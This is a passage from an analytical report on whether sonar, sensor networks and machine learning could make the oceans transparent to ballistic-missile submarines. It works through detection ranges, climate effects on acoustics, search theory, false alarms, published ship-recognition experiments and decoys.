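*Ballistic boats seen as peacekeepers*, an article about Miasnikov's work, reports his argument that better quieting raises the risk of collision when one submarine trails another. A boat that can hear its target only within 180 metres has to stay that close, and at 5 knots it would cover the distance in about 70 seconds if the target stopped.

Not every navy has reached this point. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2009 that US naval intelligence expected China's next attack submarine, the Type 095, to be noisier than a Russian Akula built 20 years earlier. By 2023, American specialists whom Stefanick quotes thought China was close to building world-class nuclear submarines. He expects Chinese submarines to become quieter but finds it hard to say how soon.

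Gilli and colleagues and Stefanick agree that designers have probably already made most of the possible noise reductions in the quietest submarines, and below a certain level further quieting makes no practical difference because background noise in the sea masks what is left. The sea is also getting louder in places. According to Stefanick, noise in the Barents Sea has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has increased. Under spherical spreading, 10 dB more noise cuts a sonar's range by more than two-thirds.

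### What a warming ocean does to sonar

Most people who predict transparent oceans assume that the water will keep carrying sound as it does now. Gilli and colleagues tested this assumption with a simulation. They averaged temperature and salinity from a climate model over 1970–1999 and over 2070–2099, then calculated the speed of sound at every depth for each period. They then used an acoustic program to calculate how much sound would be lost between a submarine and a sonar.

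They did this for six areas of deep water. Three were in the North Atlantic: the Greenland Sea, the ocean beyond the Bay of Biscay, and the waters near Tenerife. The others were the Sea of Japan, the Philippine Sea and the South China Sea. For passive sonar they used a 100-hertz sound and assumed the sonar could tolerate a loss of 80 dB, which is 20 dB more than in the example above.

| Area and submarine depth | Maximum range, 1970–1999 | Maximum range, 2070–2099 |
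|---|---|---|
| Beyond Biscay, 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Beyond Biscay, 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Beyond Biscay, 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea, 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea, typical case | 10 km | 7 km |
| Sea of Japan, 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

They found no significant change near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. Spherical spreading would give a range of 10 kilometres for a loss of 80 dB. The old ranges for Atlantic boats at 200 and 300 metres are much longer than that, and the others in the table are roughly the same.

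The detection range grows in two of the six rows, both for a boat at 100 metres. A missile submarine can usually avoid this by going deeper, but it has to come up to communicate, and some boats cannot dive deep. Gilli and colleagues think this could hurt North Korea, whose submarines are noisy and limited in depth. But for a boat at 200 metres beyond the Bay of Biscay, the range falls from 60 to 20 kilometres, so an attacker would need nine times as many sensors to cover the same water.

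The study tests only whether climate change can affect sonar at all. It uses a worst-case scenario for greenhouse gas emissions and holds ocean noise, submarine loudness and sonar quality constant. Its future period begins in 2070, long after the dates in most predictions of transparency. The results are a good reason not to treat the ocean as fixed, but they would not reliably predict the detection range in any particular place in 2045.

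### What active sonar changes and what it gives away

In active sonar, the searcher emits a pulse of sound and listens for its echo. Gilli and colleagues give a maximum of 200 to 235 dB for the pulse, far more than any submarine radiates. But the sound must travel to the submarine and back, so transmission loss counts twice in the sonar equation, and the hull reflects only part of the sound that reaches it.

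With the noise, array gain and threshold from the first example, a 220 dB pulse can lose 220 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 170 dB over the round trip, or 85 dB each way, and still be detected. This assumes, as Gilli and colleagues do, that the hull neither strengthens nor weakens the echo. Under spherical spreading, the range is about 18 kilometres for both a noisy boat from 1975 and the quietest one at sea. In practice, unwanted echoes often shorten it. Doubling the range takes another 12 dB, or 16 times the power.

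Low frequencies make active sonar more useful over large areas. Most active sonars use frequencies between 1,000 and 10,000 hertz, which seawater absorbs fairly quickly. Over the past 30 years, engineers have built systems that work at much lower frequencies and have a significantly longer range. Submarines' coatings also work less well against these systems. At 100 hertz a sound wave is 15 metres long, and a thin layer of rubber absorbs little of it.

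Sending out a pulse also reveals the searcher's presence. In the example above, a submarine 100 kilometres away, more than five times the distance at which the searcher can pick up its echo, would receive the pulse about 70 dB above the level needed to detect it. The captain could tell which direction the pulse came from and leave. Stefanick adds that a submarine could in principle measure the incoming pulse and send out sound that partly cancels the echo.

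A "multistatic" sonar uses one loud source and many silent receivers placed elsewhere. The submarine's crew can tell where the source is but not where the receivers are, so they don't know which way to turn to avoid detection. Networks like this can track quiet submarines well. Stefanick expects them to help mainly the defender, who can run loud sources in waters that its own ships and aircraft control. An attacker would have to operate them for months in the middle of an ocean, where anyone could find the sources and their purpose would be obvious. With a range of 18 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 10,000 sources with receivers beside them.

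In the simulations, warming also makes active sonar less effective. Beyond the Bay of Biscay, it enlarges the acoustic shadow covering submarines deeper than 150 to 200 metres and 10 to 40 kilometres from the sonar. In the Greenland Sea, it reduces the direct range against submarines at depths of 100 or 200 metres by up to half.

### How many fixed sensors an ocean needs

A sensor that can detect a submarine up to r kilometres away covers a circle of πr² square kilometres. Dividing the patrol area by that figure gives a lower bound on the number of sensors needed. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so even the most efficient pattern needs about 21 per cent more sensors. The table uses a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, which is small for an American SSBN, and assumes that each sensor lasts five years.

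| Range of each sensor | Minimum number | Number with no gaps | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.2 million | 3.8 million | 770,000 |
| 10 km | 32,000 | 38,000 | 7,700 |
| 50 km | 1,300 | 1,500 | 310 |

Depth is another reason the network in the first row is hopeless. Much of the open ocean is around 4 kilometres deep, so a seabed sensor with a range of 1 kilometre would never hear a submarine at 200 metres. Millions of sensors would have to hang or drift at roughly the submarine's depth. The network in the second row is enormous but not absurd. At an assumed $100,000 each, its 38,000 sensors would cost $3.8 billion, plus the ships to lay them and the links to collect their data. Stefanick reports that in 2017 China planned to spend about $300 million over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. The 38,000 sensors would also produce about 4,600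 false alarms a day at the rate in the earlier example.

The few arrays in the last row would be enough to hear a loud submarine, but a quiet one requires much larger arrays. Hearing the 110 dB boat at 50 kilometres instead of 1 takes another 34 dB of array gain, and so 2,500 times as many microphones in each array. The number of arrays falls by the same factor, so under spherical spreading the attacker needs about 320 million microphones in each of the three rows. If a sound channel makes sound spread only sideways after the first kilometre, each array needs only 50 times as many microphones, and the total falls to about 6 million. The best case for an attacker is therefore a few large arrays in good positions, which is how the United States listened for Soviet submarines.

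Researchers in the Chinese navy have modelled how far two such American arrays could hear a Chinese submarine today near Miyako Island, south-west of Okinawa. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large seabed array could detect it at 5 to 63. For a fast submarine, the distances rose to 3 to 49 kilometres for the towed array and 50 to 90 for the seabed array. The modelled distances vary widely because the loss and the noise vary so much. Public estimates put American boats 15 to 25 dB quieter than Chinese ones, which under spherical spreading would reduce each distance to between a sixth and an eighteenth of its value.

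An attacker could also accept gaps. If it scattered about 3,200 sensors at random, a tenth of the number in the 10-kilometre row, a boat moving at 5 knots would come within range of one every 17 hours on average. In 17 hours the boat could have moved anywhere within an area of about 77,000 square kilometres. The detections would give the attacker a rough idea of where the boat was and greatly help an aircraft or submarine sent to look for it, but they would not be enough to hold the boat at risk.

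### Searching with moving sensors

A moving sensor searches more water than a fixed one, but it searches each part only briefly. The US Navy's anti-submarine research group, especially Bernard Koopman, developed the mathematics of search during the Second World War. Richardson's *Search Theory* dates the basic ideas to the spring of 1942.

The most important measure is sweep width, the effective width of the strip that a moving sensor searches, allowing for missed detections. Planners calculate it by adding up the chances of detecting a boat at each distance to the left or right of the sensor's path. A sensor that detects every boat within 10 kilometres on either side, and none beyond, has a sweep width of 20 kilometres, as does one that detects half of all boats out to 20 kilometres on either side. Koopman's measure lets a planner treat both sensors alike. Brintzenhofe's *Deriving Effective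 Sweep Width for Intermittent Signals* describes it as often the key number in calculating the chance of detection.

A searcher with sweep width W, moving at speed v for time t, sweeps an area of Wvt. If the boat could be anywhere in a patrol area A with equal likelihood, the chance of finding it follows in three steps:

1. Divide the searcher's path into n short pieces. Each sweeps an area of Wvt/n, so the chance that the boat is in that strip is Wvt/(nA).
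2. Assume that the boat's movements make each piece a fresh, independent try. The chance that all n of them miss is then (1 − Wvt/(nA)) multiplied by itself n times.
3. As the pieces get shorter and n grows, this product approaches exp(−Wvt/A). The chance of finding the boat is therefore P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A).

With a sweep width of 20 kilometres and a speed of 10 knots, a searcher covers about 370 square kilometres an hour and needs about 3.1 years to sweep 10 million square kilometres once. If the boat stood still, a searcher going up and down in parallel lines would be certain to find it in that time. If the boat is moving, the random search formula gives only a 63 per cent chance of finding it in one full sweep. A 95 per cent chance takes three times as long, or about 9.2 years, and 99 per cent takes more than 14. Alan Washburn's textbook *Search and Detection* (2014) treats the case of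 a moving boat, and Stefanick draws on the book for his own estimates.

Search time falls in proportion to the number of searchers. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular boat during a 77-day patrol, an attacker would need 44 searchers, nearly the number of attack submarines in the US Navy. To have the same chance of finding it within a day, it would need about 3,400. These figures assume a detection range of 10 kilometres. If the range is 1 kilometre, the attacker would need ten times as many searchers.

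The formula is simplified and could be wrong in either direction. Intelligence about the boat's habits would shrink the search area. A boat that hears the searcher first can move out of the way, and then the tries are no longer independent of what the searcher does.

Koopman also worked out what happens when two searches compete, and Stefanick applies the result to bastions. Suppose an attack submarine with a sweep width of 20 kilometres is looking for an SSBN, and the defender has scattered 30 small sensors on the seabed, each able to hear the attack submarine from up to 1 kilometre away. Each sensor has a sweep width of 2 kilometres, so together they have 60. The attack submarine is three times as likely to come within range of a sensor as to find the SSBN, so the defender makes the first detection in three cases out of four. With ten sensors, the odds would be even. A few dozen cheap sensors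 can therefore shift the odds in the defender's favour, while an attacker in the open ocean may need tens of thousands.

### Where optimists and sceptics choose different numbers

Range matters most because the number of fixed sensors needed is inversely proportional to its square. Under spherical spreading, every 10 dB of error in the source level, the noise or the array gain changes that number by a factor of ten. Public estimates of source level for Chinese submarines alone span 10 dB. Replacing the 110 dB boat with a 95 dB one would raise the minimum in the first row of the table from 3.2 million to about 100 million sensors. A factor-of-two error in patrol area, sensor life or cost per sensor changes the total cost by only a factor of two.

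The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* (2019) describes a Cold War calculation by Roger Speed, a consultant to the US Navy, that Soviet ships towing arrays across the oceans could locate American SSBNs. Whether such a search could work also depends heavily on the assumed detection range. If 100 ships travelling at 10 knots could each hear a submarine up to 100 kilometres away on either side, they would sweep 10 million square kilometres in 27 hours. At a range of 1 kilometre, they would need 112 days.

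People who expect transparency mostly think it will come from large numbers of sensors of different kinds. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) expect the oceans to be broadly transparent by the 2050s and think that further quieting will matter less and less. Baker foresees "ubiquitous sensing" as uncrewed vessels multiply. On this view, the passive sonar equation for a single sensor is the wrong test, because a network could combine many weak signals of different kinds. That objection is reasonable, and an analysis of sound alone cannot settle it. But to bring the number of sensors down to tens of thousands, the combined network would still need an effective range of about 10 kilometres against a very quiet boat. That takes 20 dB more than the 1-kilometre example, or 35 dB more if the boat is as quiet as in the American estimate.

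Sceptics assume a slow, well-maintained boat in a very large ocean. Asia Times contrasts the engineer David Stupples's prediction that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s with an analysis by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Black and Kaushal respond to Chinese articles claiming that a new detection system could cut enemy submarines' chances of survival to 5 per cent. They say this would take several layers of linked active and passive sensors, and presumably a lot of data on what each target sounds like. But the sceptics' assumptions fit an American SSBN in the Atlantic much better than a Chinese one in the South China Sea, where the area is smaller and the boat is probably louder.

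The two sides also differ on how long the sensors would survive. Chinese authors whose work Martinson summarises argue that the United States has too few forces to watch all of the East and South China Seas at all times, and that China could find and remove individual parts of the American network. Stefanick cites a Norwegian undersea surveillance network whose cables were found in 2021 to have unexplained cuts. In a long war, a sensor that would last five years in peacetime might last only days.

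This protects SSBNs less against a surprise attack, because the network then has to work only until the weapons arrive. But the attacker would first have to lay the network. At 100 sensors a day, laying 38,000 would take more than a year, and the other side could watch the ships at work, recover some of the sensors and move its patrols elsewhere.

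## Estimating what machine learning adds to sonar

Better processing could reduce the number of sensors needed to cover an ocean without moving or enlarging any of them. Sanchez finds that, of the technologies in the debate, only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and expects the improvement to be gradual. How much it adds depends on why navies miss submarines. Machine learning can help find submarines that sensors recorded but navies missed for lack of analysis, but it can do little when too little of a submarine's sound reaches the sensors.

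### Whether navies lacked analysis or signal

The American Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) used a network of seabed microphones to track Soviet submarines from the 1950s onwards. Cables carried the sound to stations on shore, where machines printed it as a chart of frequency against time. A steady tone from a pump or a propeller shaft appeared as a line. Analysts searched the charts by eye for faint lines and compared them with the known tones of Soviet submarines. The long paper record helped, because the eye can pick out a line that lasts for an hour even if no single minute of it stands out. Computers later analysed more frequencies and directions at once, and screens replaced the paper.

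Chinese navy modelling near Miyako Island, reported by Stefanick, suggests how much detection range can depend on the method of analysis. Against a slow submarine, a SOSUS array had a range of 5 to 52 kilometres when it measured total sound over a wide band, and 30 to 63 kilometres when it looked for individual tones. Looking for tones multiplied the low estimate by six but raised the high one by only a fifth. SOSUS analysts were already doing this, so a learning program has to improve on the range of 30 to 63 kilometres.

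Sidharth Kaushal, the British analyst who doubted the Chinese claims about a new detection system, says in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* that navies have had very good sensors for a long time, and that the hard part is sorting the signal from the noise. This work is tiring for people, and he expects machine learning to make it much simpler. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, says in the same article that navies had already been using AI in submarine hunts for about a decade.

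For a large network, the staffing figures support Kaushal. Covering 10 million square kilometres takes at least 32,000 sensors if each has a range of 10 kilometres. If one operator could watch eight sensors, the network would need 4,000 operators on duty at all times and perhaps 20,000 in total to cover all shifts, so no navy would monitor it without automation.

But a lack of analysis doesn't explain every failure. HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant had trained operators and modern computers on board when they collided. USS Batfish was already following a much noisier boat but lost it when a storm came up. A better program might have found some trace of the target in these cases, but nobody outside the navies can check the recordings. Kaushal's view fits loud boats and large networks best. With the quietest boats, the lack of signal is probably a bigger problem than the lack of analysis.

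### Getting the data to a computer

A program can only combine data that reach it, and water is a poor medium for sending data. A sensor with 32 microphones, each sampled 2,000 times a second at 16 bits per sample, produces about a million bits a second. An acoustic link, which sends data as sound, might carry 5,000 bits a second over a few kilometres. At that rate, two minutes of recording would take nearly seven hours to send.

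The sensor could instead run the detection itself and send only a contact report of perhaps 200 bits, which would take a twenty-fifth of a second to transmit. Stefanick notes that such reports reduce the data by many orders of magnitude but also discard information. Comparing a doubtful sound with another sensor's data might have turned it into a detection, but nobody can make that comparison if neither sensor reports the sound.

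Power is another limit. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) treats energy as the main constraint on an underwater sensor network and calculates energy use from the length of each link and the signal quality required. In the "federated" approach, the sensors train their programs locally and share updates to the programs instead of raw data. The sensors transmit much less data this way, but a computer cannot compare the same faint sound at several sensors.

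Cables solve both problems, as they did for SOSUS, and work well for a few large arrays. But 32,000 sensors would be about 18 kilometres apart, and connecting each to its neighbour would take more than 500,000 kilometres of cable. A floating antenna can also send far more data than an acoustic link, but an adversary may see it or jam its signal.

### What learning programs do with sonar data

A machine-learning program contains many adjustable values, often millions, which its developers tune on examples until its answers are mostly right. In sonar, the most common task is classification, or deciding what made a sound. Classification also helps to reject clutter, the whales, ships and echoes that would otherwise cause false alarms.

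A program can also adapt to local noise. Suppose a submarine adds 3 per cent to the sound power arriving from one direction. Detecting this requires an estimate of the normal power that is accurate to within 3 per cent, or about 0.13 dB. But the noise can change by several decibels when the wind rises or a ship passes. A program trained on how the noise in one place varies with weather and traffic can predict the normal level better than a fixed rule.

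The most powerful use may be track-before-detect, which waits until after tracking to decide whether a submarine is present. The program adds up the evidence along each of many paths a submarine could have taken, and reports a submarine only if the total for a path is high enough. Traces too weak to report at any one moment can therefore still contribute to a detection.

This is harder with passive sonar because the listener does not know what sound the target is making. Ito and Bando (2026) point out in *Subspace Track-before-Detect for Passive Multi-Target Tracking with Unknown Source Signals* that existing methods usually assume that a target's position and motion alone determine what the sensors receive. Their method tests whether the sound reaches the microphones in the pattern expected from a given position, whatever the sound is.

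Tests at sea can be much easier than a real search. *Sparse Signal Reconstruction for Track-Before-Detect* (2025) uses 20 minutes of real recordings from 21 microphones in shallow water. The target was a moving loudspeaker playing seven tones at known frequencies, well above the noise, whereas an SSBN's crew would avoid giving searchers such a clear signal.

Programs can also help direct a search by choosing where to place sensors and how sensitive to make each one. Mosalli, Blouin and Aghdam (2026) do this with conventional optimisation instead of machine learning in *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget*. They simulate a line of sensors guarding a deep-water passage, where the whole network may produce only a fixed number of false alarms. Allowing some sensors more false alarms than others raised their measure of the barrier's strength by 14.9 per cent, with no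 extra sensors. If a submarine on the least-watched route originally had a 90 per cent chance of being detected, that improvement would raise that chance to about 93 per cent.

### The best that any detector can do

There is a mathematical limit to how well any program can detect a submarine in a recording. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the recording if a submarine is present divided by its probability if there is only noise. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for a given rate of false alarms, no rule detects submarines more often than reporting one whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold. The limit also applies to a neural network, because it too is a rule for turning recordings into decisions.

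In a simple case the best rule is very simple. Suppose the noise and the submarine's sound are both random, with average powers N and S, and the recording consists of many independent samples. If E is the sum of the squares of the samples, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

constant + (E/2) × (1/N − 1/(N + S)).

The second bracket is positive, so the ratio rises whenever E rises. The best possible detector therefore just measures the total energy and compares it with a threshold. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) obtains the same result for an eavesdropper trying to detect messages between underwater drones, and *Covert Communications over Enormous Fluid Antenna Systems (E-FAS)* (2026) obtains it for radio.

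A submarine may emit tones, and noise may come in bursts from ice or animals. The best possible detector would account for such details, but nobody knows exactly what it would look like. Machine learning can help because it can pick up patterns in the noise that engineers have not described. But it can at most close the gap between existing processing and the best possible detector, so a navy with poor processing has more to gain than one that has refined its methods for decades.

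More data raise the limit itself. When an energy detector listens for longer, the submarine's total energy grows in proportion to the time, while the random fluctuations in the noise grow only with its square root. Ten times the listening time therefore reveals a signal √10, or about 3.2, times weaker, a gain of 5 dB. Mosalli and colleagues give the detection threshold as

DT = 10 log₁₀(λ) − 5 log₁₀(TW),

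where T is the listening time in seconds, W is the range of frequencies in hertz, and λ is how far above the average noise the energy must be to trigger an alarm, in standard deviations.

A detector that has the exact waveform can gain up to 10 dB instead of 5. An active sonar has the waveform because it transmitted the signal, as *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) points out, but a passive sonar has no such reference.

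The table shows what different gains would be worth under spherical spreading, starting from 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres.

| Processing gain | New range | Sensors needed | Listening time for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | 14 km | 16,000 | 4 times as long |
| 5 dB | 18 km | 10,000 | 10 times as long |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 3,200 | 100 times as long |
| 20 dB | 100 km | 320 | 10,000 times as long |

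Even a 3 dB gain is valuable, because it halves the number of sensors needed from 32,000 to 16,000. But the number returns to 32,000 if the next class of submarine is 3 dB quieter or the sea becomes 3 dB noisier. A gain in processing might last longer against the quietest boats, because their designers probably have little noise left to remove.

The attacker also needs the largest improvement against those boats, a gain of 20 dB to raise its detection range from 1 kilometre to 10. To get that from longer listening alone, a detector that normally listens for 100 seconds would have to listen for a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. A boat at 5 knots would cross a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres in just over two hours at most, which is long enough for a gain of about 9 dB. Stefanick adds that random changes in the water scramble the sound over time, which limits the benefit of listening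 for longer.

### What a network could gain by combining weak signals

Sensors spread far apart add little at any one moment, although those who expect transparent oceans reply that a network need not rely on one sensor. Four sensors at the corners of a square receive equally strong signals from a boat in the middle, and combining their energy gains about 3 dB. If the boat is closer to one of them, the gain is smaller. A second sensor twice as far from the boat as the first receives a quarter of the intensity and adds only about 0.1 dB.

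Combining data over time is more promising. A network that follows possible paths for 24 hours, instead of deciding every two minutes, has 720 times as much listening time. In theory this is worth about 14 dB if the signal stays equally strong along the way. Testing many paths creates more chances for a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. To test a million paths and still have only a one in 10,000 chance of any false alarm, λ must rise from 3.7 to 6.4, which reduces the gain by only 2.3 dB. That would leave nearly 12 dB, enough to reduce the number of sensors by a factor of about 15.

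This is probably the best technical argument for expecting a large effect from better processing. The calculation assumes that the network receives the raw data, that the boat's real path is among those tested, and that the noise is predictable. The last assumption is very demanding. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, a signal just strong enough to detect after 24 hours would add only about 0.07 per cent to the noise, so the network's estimate of the average noise at each sensor would have to be accurate to within a few parts in 10,000. Looking for narrow tones makes this easier, but the quietest boats have few detectable tones.

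### Counting false alarms

If each of 32,000 sensors produces one false alarm a week, the network produces nearly 4,600 a day. If checking each one took an aircraft two hours, about 380 aircraft would have to be in the air at all times.

Suppose ten SSBNs are moving through the network at 5 knots. Each enters the range of a new sensor about 14 times a day, producing a total of about 140 true contacts a day, or 3 per cent of all reports. A program that dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the true contacts would leave about 46 false alarms and 128 true contacts. Nearly three in four of the remaining reports would be true, and a few aircraft could check the false ones. If the program dismissed only 90 per cent of the false alarms, about 460 would remain, and only about one report in five would be true.

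A navy could instead use the program to make the sensors more sensitive. Suppose it let the chance of a false alarm per decision rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and relied on the program to remove the extra false alarms. In Mosalli's formula, λ would fall from 3.7 to 2.3, a gain of 2 dB. The network would need about 37 per cent fewer sensors. But this works only if the program can tell false alarms from real submarines, as it may when whales or fishing boats cause them. If the noise is purely random, the energy detector has already used all the available information.

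Stefanick tests whether false alarms matter to a single hunter by multiplying their number per hour by the hours needed to check each one. If an attack submarine gets one false alarm every 12 hours and spends six hours checking it, the product is 0.5. Each hour of searching then leads to half an hour of checking, so the search takes about 50 per cent longer. If the product is far below one, better classification hardly speeds up the search.

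### What the recognition experiments found

Public research mostly tests whether a program can recognise types of merchant ship, and the scores are often very high. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a program trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and retrained it on ship noise. They used two standard collections of recordings: DeepShip, which covers 265 ships off western Canada, and the smaller ShipsEar, from north-western Spain. The program correctly classified over 99 per cent of five-second clips in both.

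These scores overstate how well such a program would do with a new ship. Huang and colleagues divided the clips between training and testing, so clips of the same ship could appear in both. The program could then score well by recognizing ships from its training clips.

In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting clips of the same ship appear in both training and testing. They trained the same kind of program twice on each of three collections, once with clips split at random and once with every ship confined to either training or testing. Their own collection, one of the three, has 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels.

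| Collection | Accuracy with clips split at random | Accuracy with new ships | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% | 25% |
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% | 20% |
| UniqueShip, balanced version | 83% | 67% | 20% |

The programs still did better than guessing, so they had learned something general about types of ship. But the ships recorded in DeepShip and UniqueShip were within 2 kilometres of the microphone, and merchant ships are far louder than SSBNs. Even under these easier conditions, the best program was wrong about new ships a third of the time.

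Doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about 1. This suggests that recording many different ships helps more than recording a few for longer. If the trend for ships continued, going from 67 to 90 per cent by adding ships alone would take at least 500 times as many. This is a crude extrapolation, and better programs could change it.

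Programs also have trouble recognising ships in new waters. Huang and colleagues trained programs on the Canadian recordings and tested them on 30 Spanish recordings of passenger ships. Ordinary neural networks recognised only 53 to 70 per cent of them. The program first trained on speech recognised 29 of the 30, or 97 per cent, though it got only 80 per cent of five-second clips right. This suggests that training on unrelated sound can help a program cope with a new place. But the test contained only passenger ships, so a program that always answered "passenger ship" would have scored 100 per cent.

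A fair test should reflect how a navy would use the program, which would be trained on old recordings and applied to new ones. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) splits the DeepShip recordings this way, training on those made up to November 2017 and testing on later ones. With this split, almost 60 per cent of the test samples come from ships that are not in the training data.

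All these experiments use recordings of either a ship or clearly empty sea. *From Signals to Evidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of finding a submarine. The researchers connected a language model to a program that analyses sound from a ring of 32 microphones, and asked it to detect simulated targets in two-minute recordings. The background combined real ocean noise at low frequencies with artificial noise at higher ones. In the hardest cases, the noise was 1,000 times as powerful as the target's sound. The system found all 1,440 targets and raised no false alarms in 288 recordings without a target.

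But a much simpler energy detector might also have achieved the perfect score. Listening for 120 seconds over a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz gives a time-bandwidth product (TW) of 120,000, whose square root is about 346. The target has a thousandth of the noise power, and 32 microphones can improve this ratio by a factor of up to 32, to 0.032. In ideal noise, the signal would therefore be about 346 × 0.032, or 11, standard deviations above the average, and five would be plenty for detection. The comparison is rough because the real noise in the background was probably less regular than ideal noise. Even so, the perfect score does not show that the language model detects anything an energy detector would miss.

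The system also gave the correct bearing in 1,420 cases, but its distance estimates were off by an average of 8.8 kilometres. Guessing 7.5 kilometres every time would have given an average error of 6.8 kilometres. The targets were in the same 96 positions in training and testing. Li and colleagues leave moving targets and recordings from the sea to future work.

None of these experiments measures how many decibels machine learning gains over good conventional processing when detecting a quiet submarine. The argument depends on that number, and navies that have it are unlikely to publish it.

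### The sonar trial at RIMPAC 2026

In July 2026, the US Navy tested SensorMAX, a machine-learning system developed by Lockheed Martin, during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) near Hawaii. Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that transmit sound by radio. SensorMAX analysed the sound and helped the crews identify targets (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

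When the system picked up a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the program and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed says that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can manage eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before.

The trial supports Kaushal's view that machine learning can relieve overloaded operators. It also shows a practical way of dealing with unfamiliar sounds, the weakness Hashemi and colleagues found, but somebody still has to label each new sound correctly before the program can learn it. Lockheed's figures do not include a detection range, a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so they can't be used to estimate the gain in decibels. A helicopter that can use twice as many sonobuoys can search up to twice the area at a time, but each sonobuoy's detection range stays the same.

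### Scarce recordings, decoys and possible answers

A program that learns from examples needs recordings of its target, and good recordings of quiet SSBNs are scarce. The world has only 44 of these boats, while the UniqueShip dataset covers more than 4,000 ships. An adversary must get close to a boat to record it well. It may manage this as the boat leaves port, but the boat may sound different there than on a slow, deep patrol. Navies certainly have better recordings than the public collections, so public experiments may understate what navies can do.

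However, a navy may not need a program that recognises every possible submarine. If it has recorded all the boats in a fleet, a program that memorised them would be useful. Admiral Jeremiah claimed that his intelligence officer knew Soviet submarines by hull number, which implies that people could do something like this. The program would still have to recognise the same boat on a different day, at a different speed and with different equipment.

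*Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) shows how easily a test of whether a program can recognise individual ships by their sound can mislead. The score is how often the program rates two recordings of the same ship as more alike than recordings of two different ships, where 0.5 is chance. The program scored 0.857 on recordings from ShipsEar when they were mixed with another collection, but about 0.30 of that came from recognising the site and the recording equipment, leaving about 0.56. ShipsEar is poorly suited to this test because it has only 12 ships with more than one recording, and the repeats were minutes apart. But a navy that had recorded each adversary boat once, from one array, would also have trouble separating the boat's sound from the effects of the site and equipment.

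Simulation could supply the missing examples. Li and colleagues generated all their targets on a computer, and a navy could simulate one boat in thousands of different sea conditions. This should help with new waters, but less with a boat nobody has recorded, because someone has to specify what the boat sounds like. Simulated and real recordings also differ in ways that can cause a program to make mistakes. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which deals with communication signals instead of ships, treats moving from simulation to the sea and moving to new waters as separate problems. A program could also learn the normal background and report anything unusual, which requires no recordings of submarines. But the sea is full of unusual sounds, so false alarms would probably increase.

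Decoys are harder to deal with because their makers can copy the real boat. If a decoy sounded exactly like an SSBN, the likelihood ratio between the two would be one for every recording, and no program could tell them apart by sound. Real decoys are imperfect. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. Stefanick reports a stated range of 1,400 kilometres, enough for about six days at 5 knots, but says nobody can independently verify the drone's status. Generative AI could make the imitation more convincing, though Stefanick doesn't expect a dramatic improvement, since a plain recording already works fairly well.

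Combining different kinds of sensor, known as fusion, is a reasonable answer to decoys. A small drone that sounds like an SSBN may not have the same echo or magnetic field. If a decoy fools the sonar half the time and an independent second sensor one time in ten, it fools both one time in twenty. However, the second sensor has to get close enough to work, and the decoy's designer can try to imitate the signature it detects. An attacker with enough weapons could also attack both the decoys and the real boats, if it could track them all.

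The defender can use the same learning methods, often with better data. Stefanick notes that a navy with fixed sensors near its own coast can record the background continuously and knows where many of its own vessels are, so it can label the recordings correctly. An attacker in distant waters has neither advantage. In a bastion, machine learning may therefore help the defender find attack submarines before it helps those submarines find the SSBNs. In the open ocean the defender has no such network, and an SSBN depends mainly on its own quietness and the size of the sea. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent.

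## Testing claims for magnetic, gravity and quantum sensors

Making a submarine quieter does not protect it against sensors that do not use sound. Since 2017, news reports have suggested that quantum versions of magnetic and gravity sensors could expose submarines at long range. Public evidence supports detection ranges of a few kilometres at best for magnetic sensors and no more than about 200 metres for gravity sensors.

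### How a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field

The Earth's magnetic field magnetises steel, so a submarine acts like a weak bar magnet and slightly changes the field around it. Magnetic anomaly detection is the search for this change. The field passes from water into air almost unchanged, so an aircraft can measure it.

The anomaly fades quickly with distance because a magnet has two opposite poles, whose effects nearly cancel from far away. Each pole's effect falls with the square of the distance r. For poles a length L apart, their combined effect is proportional to 1/r² − 1/(r + L)², which is close to 2L/r³ when r is much larger than L. Doubling the distance therefore divides the anomaly by eight.

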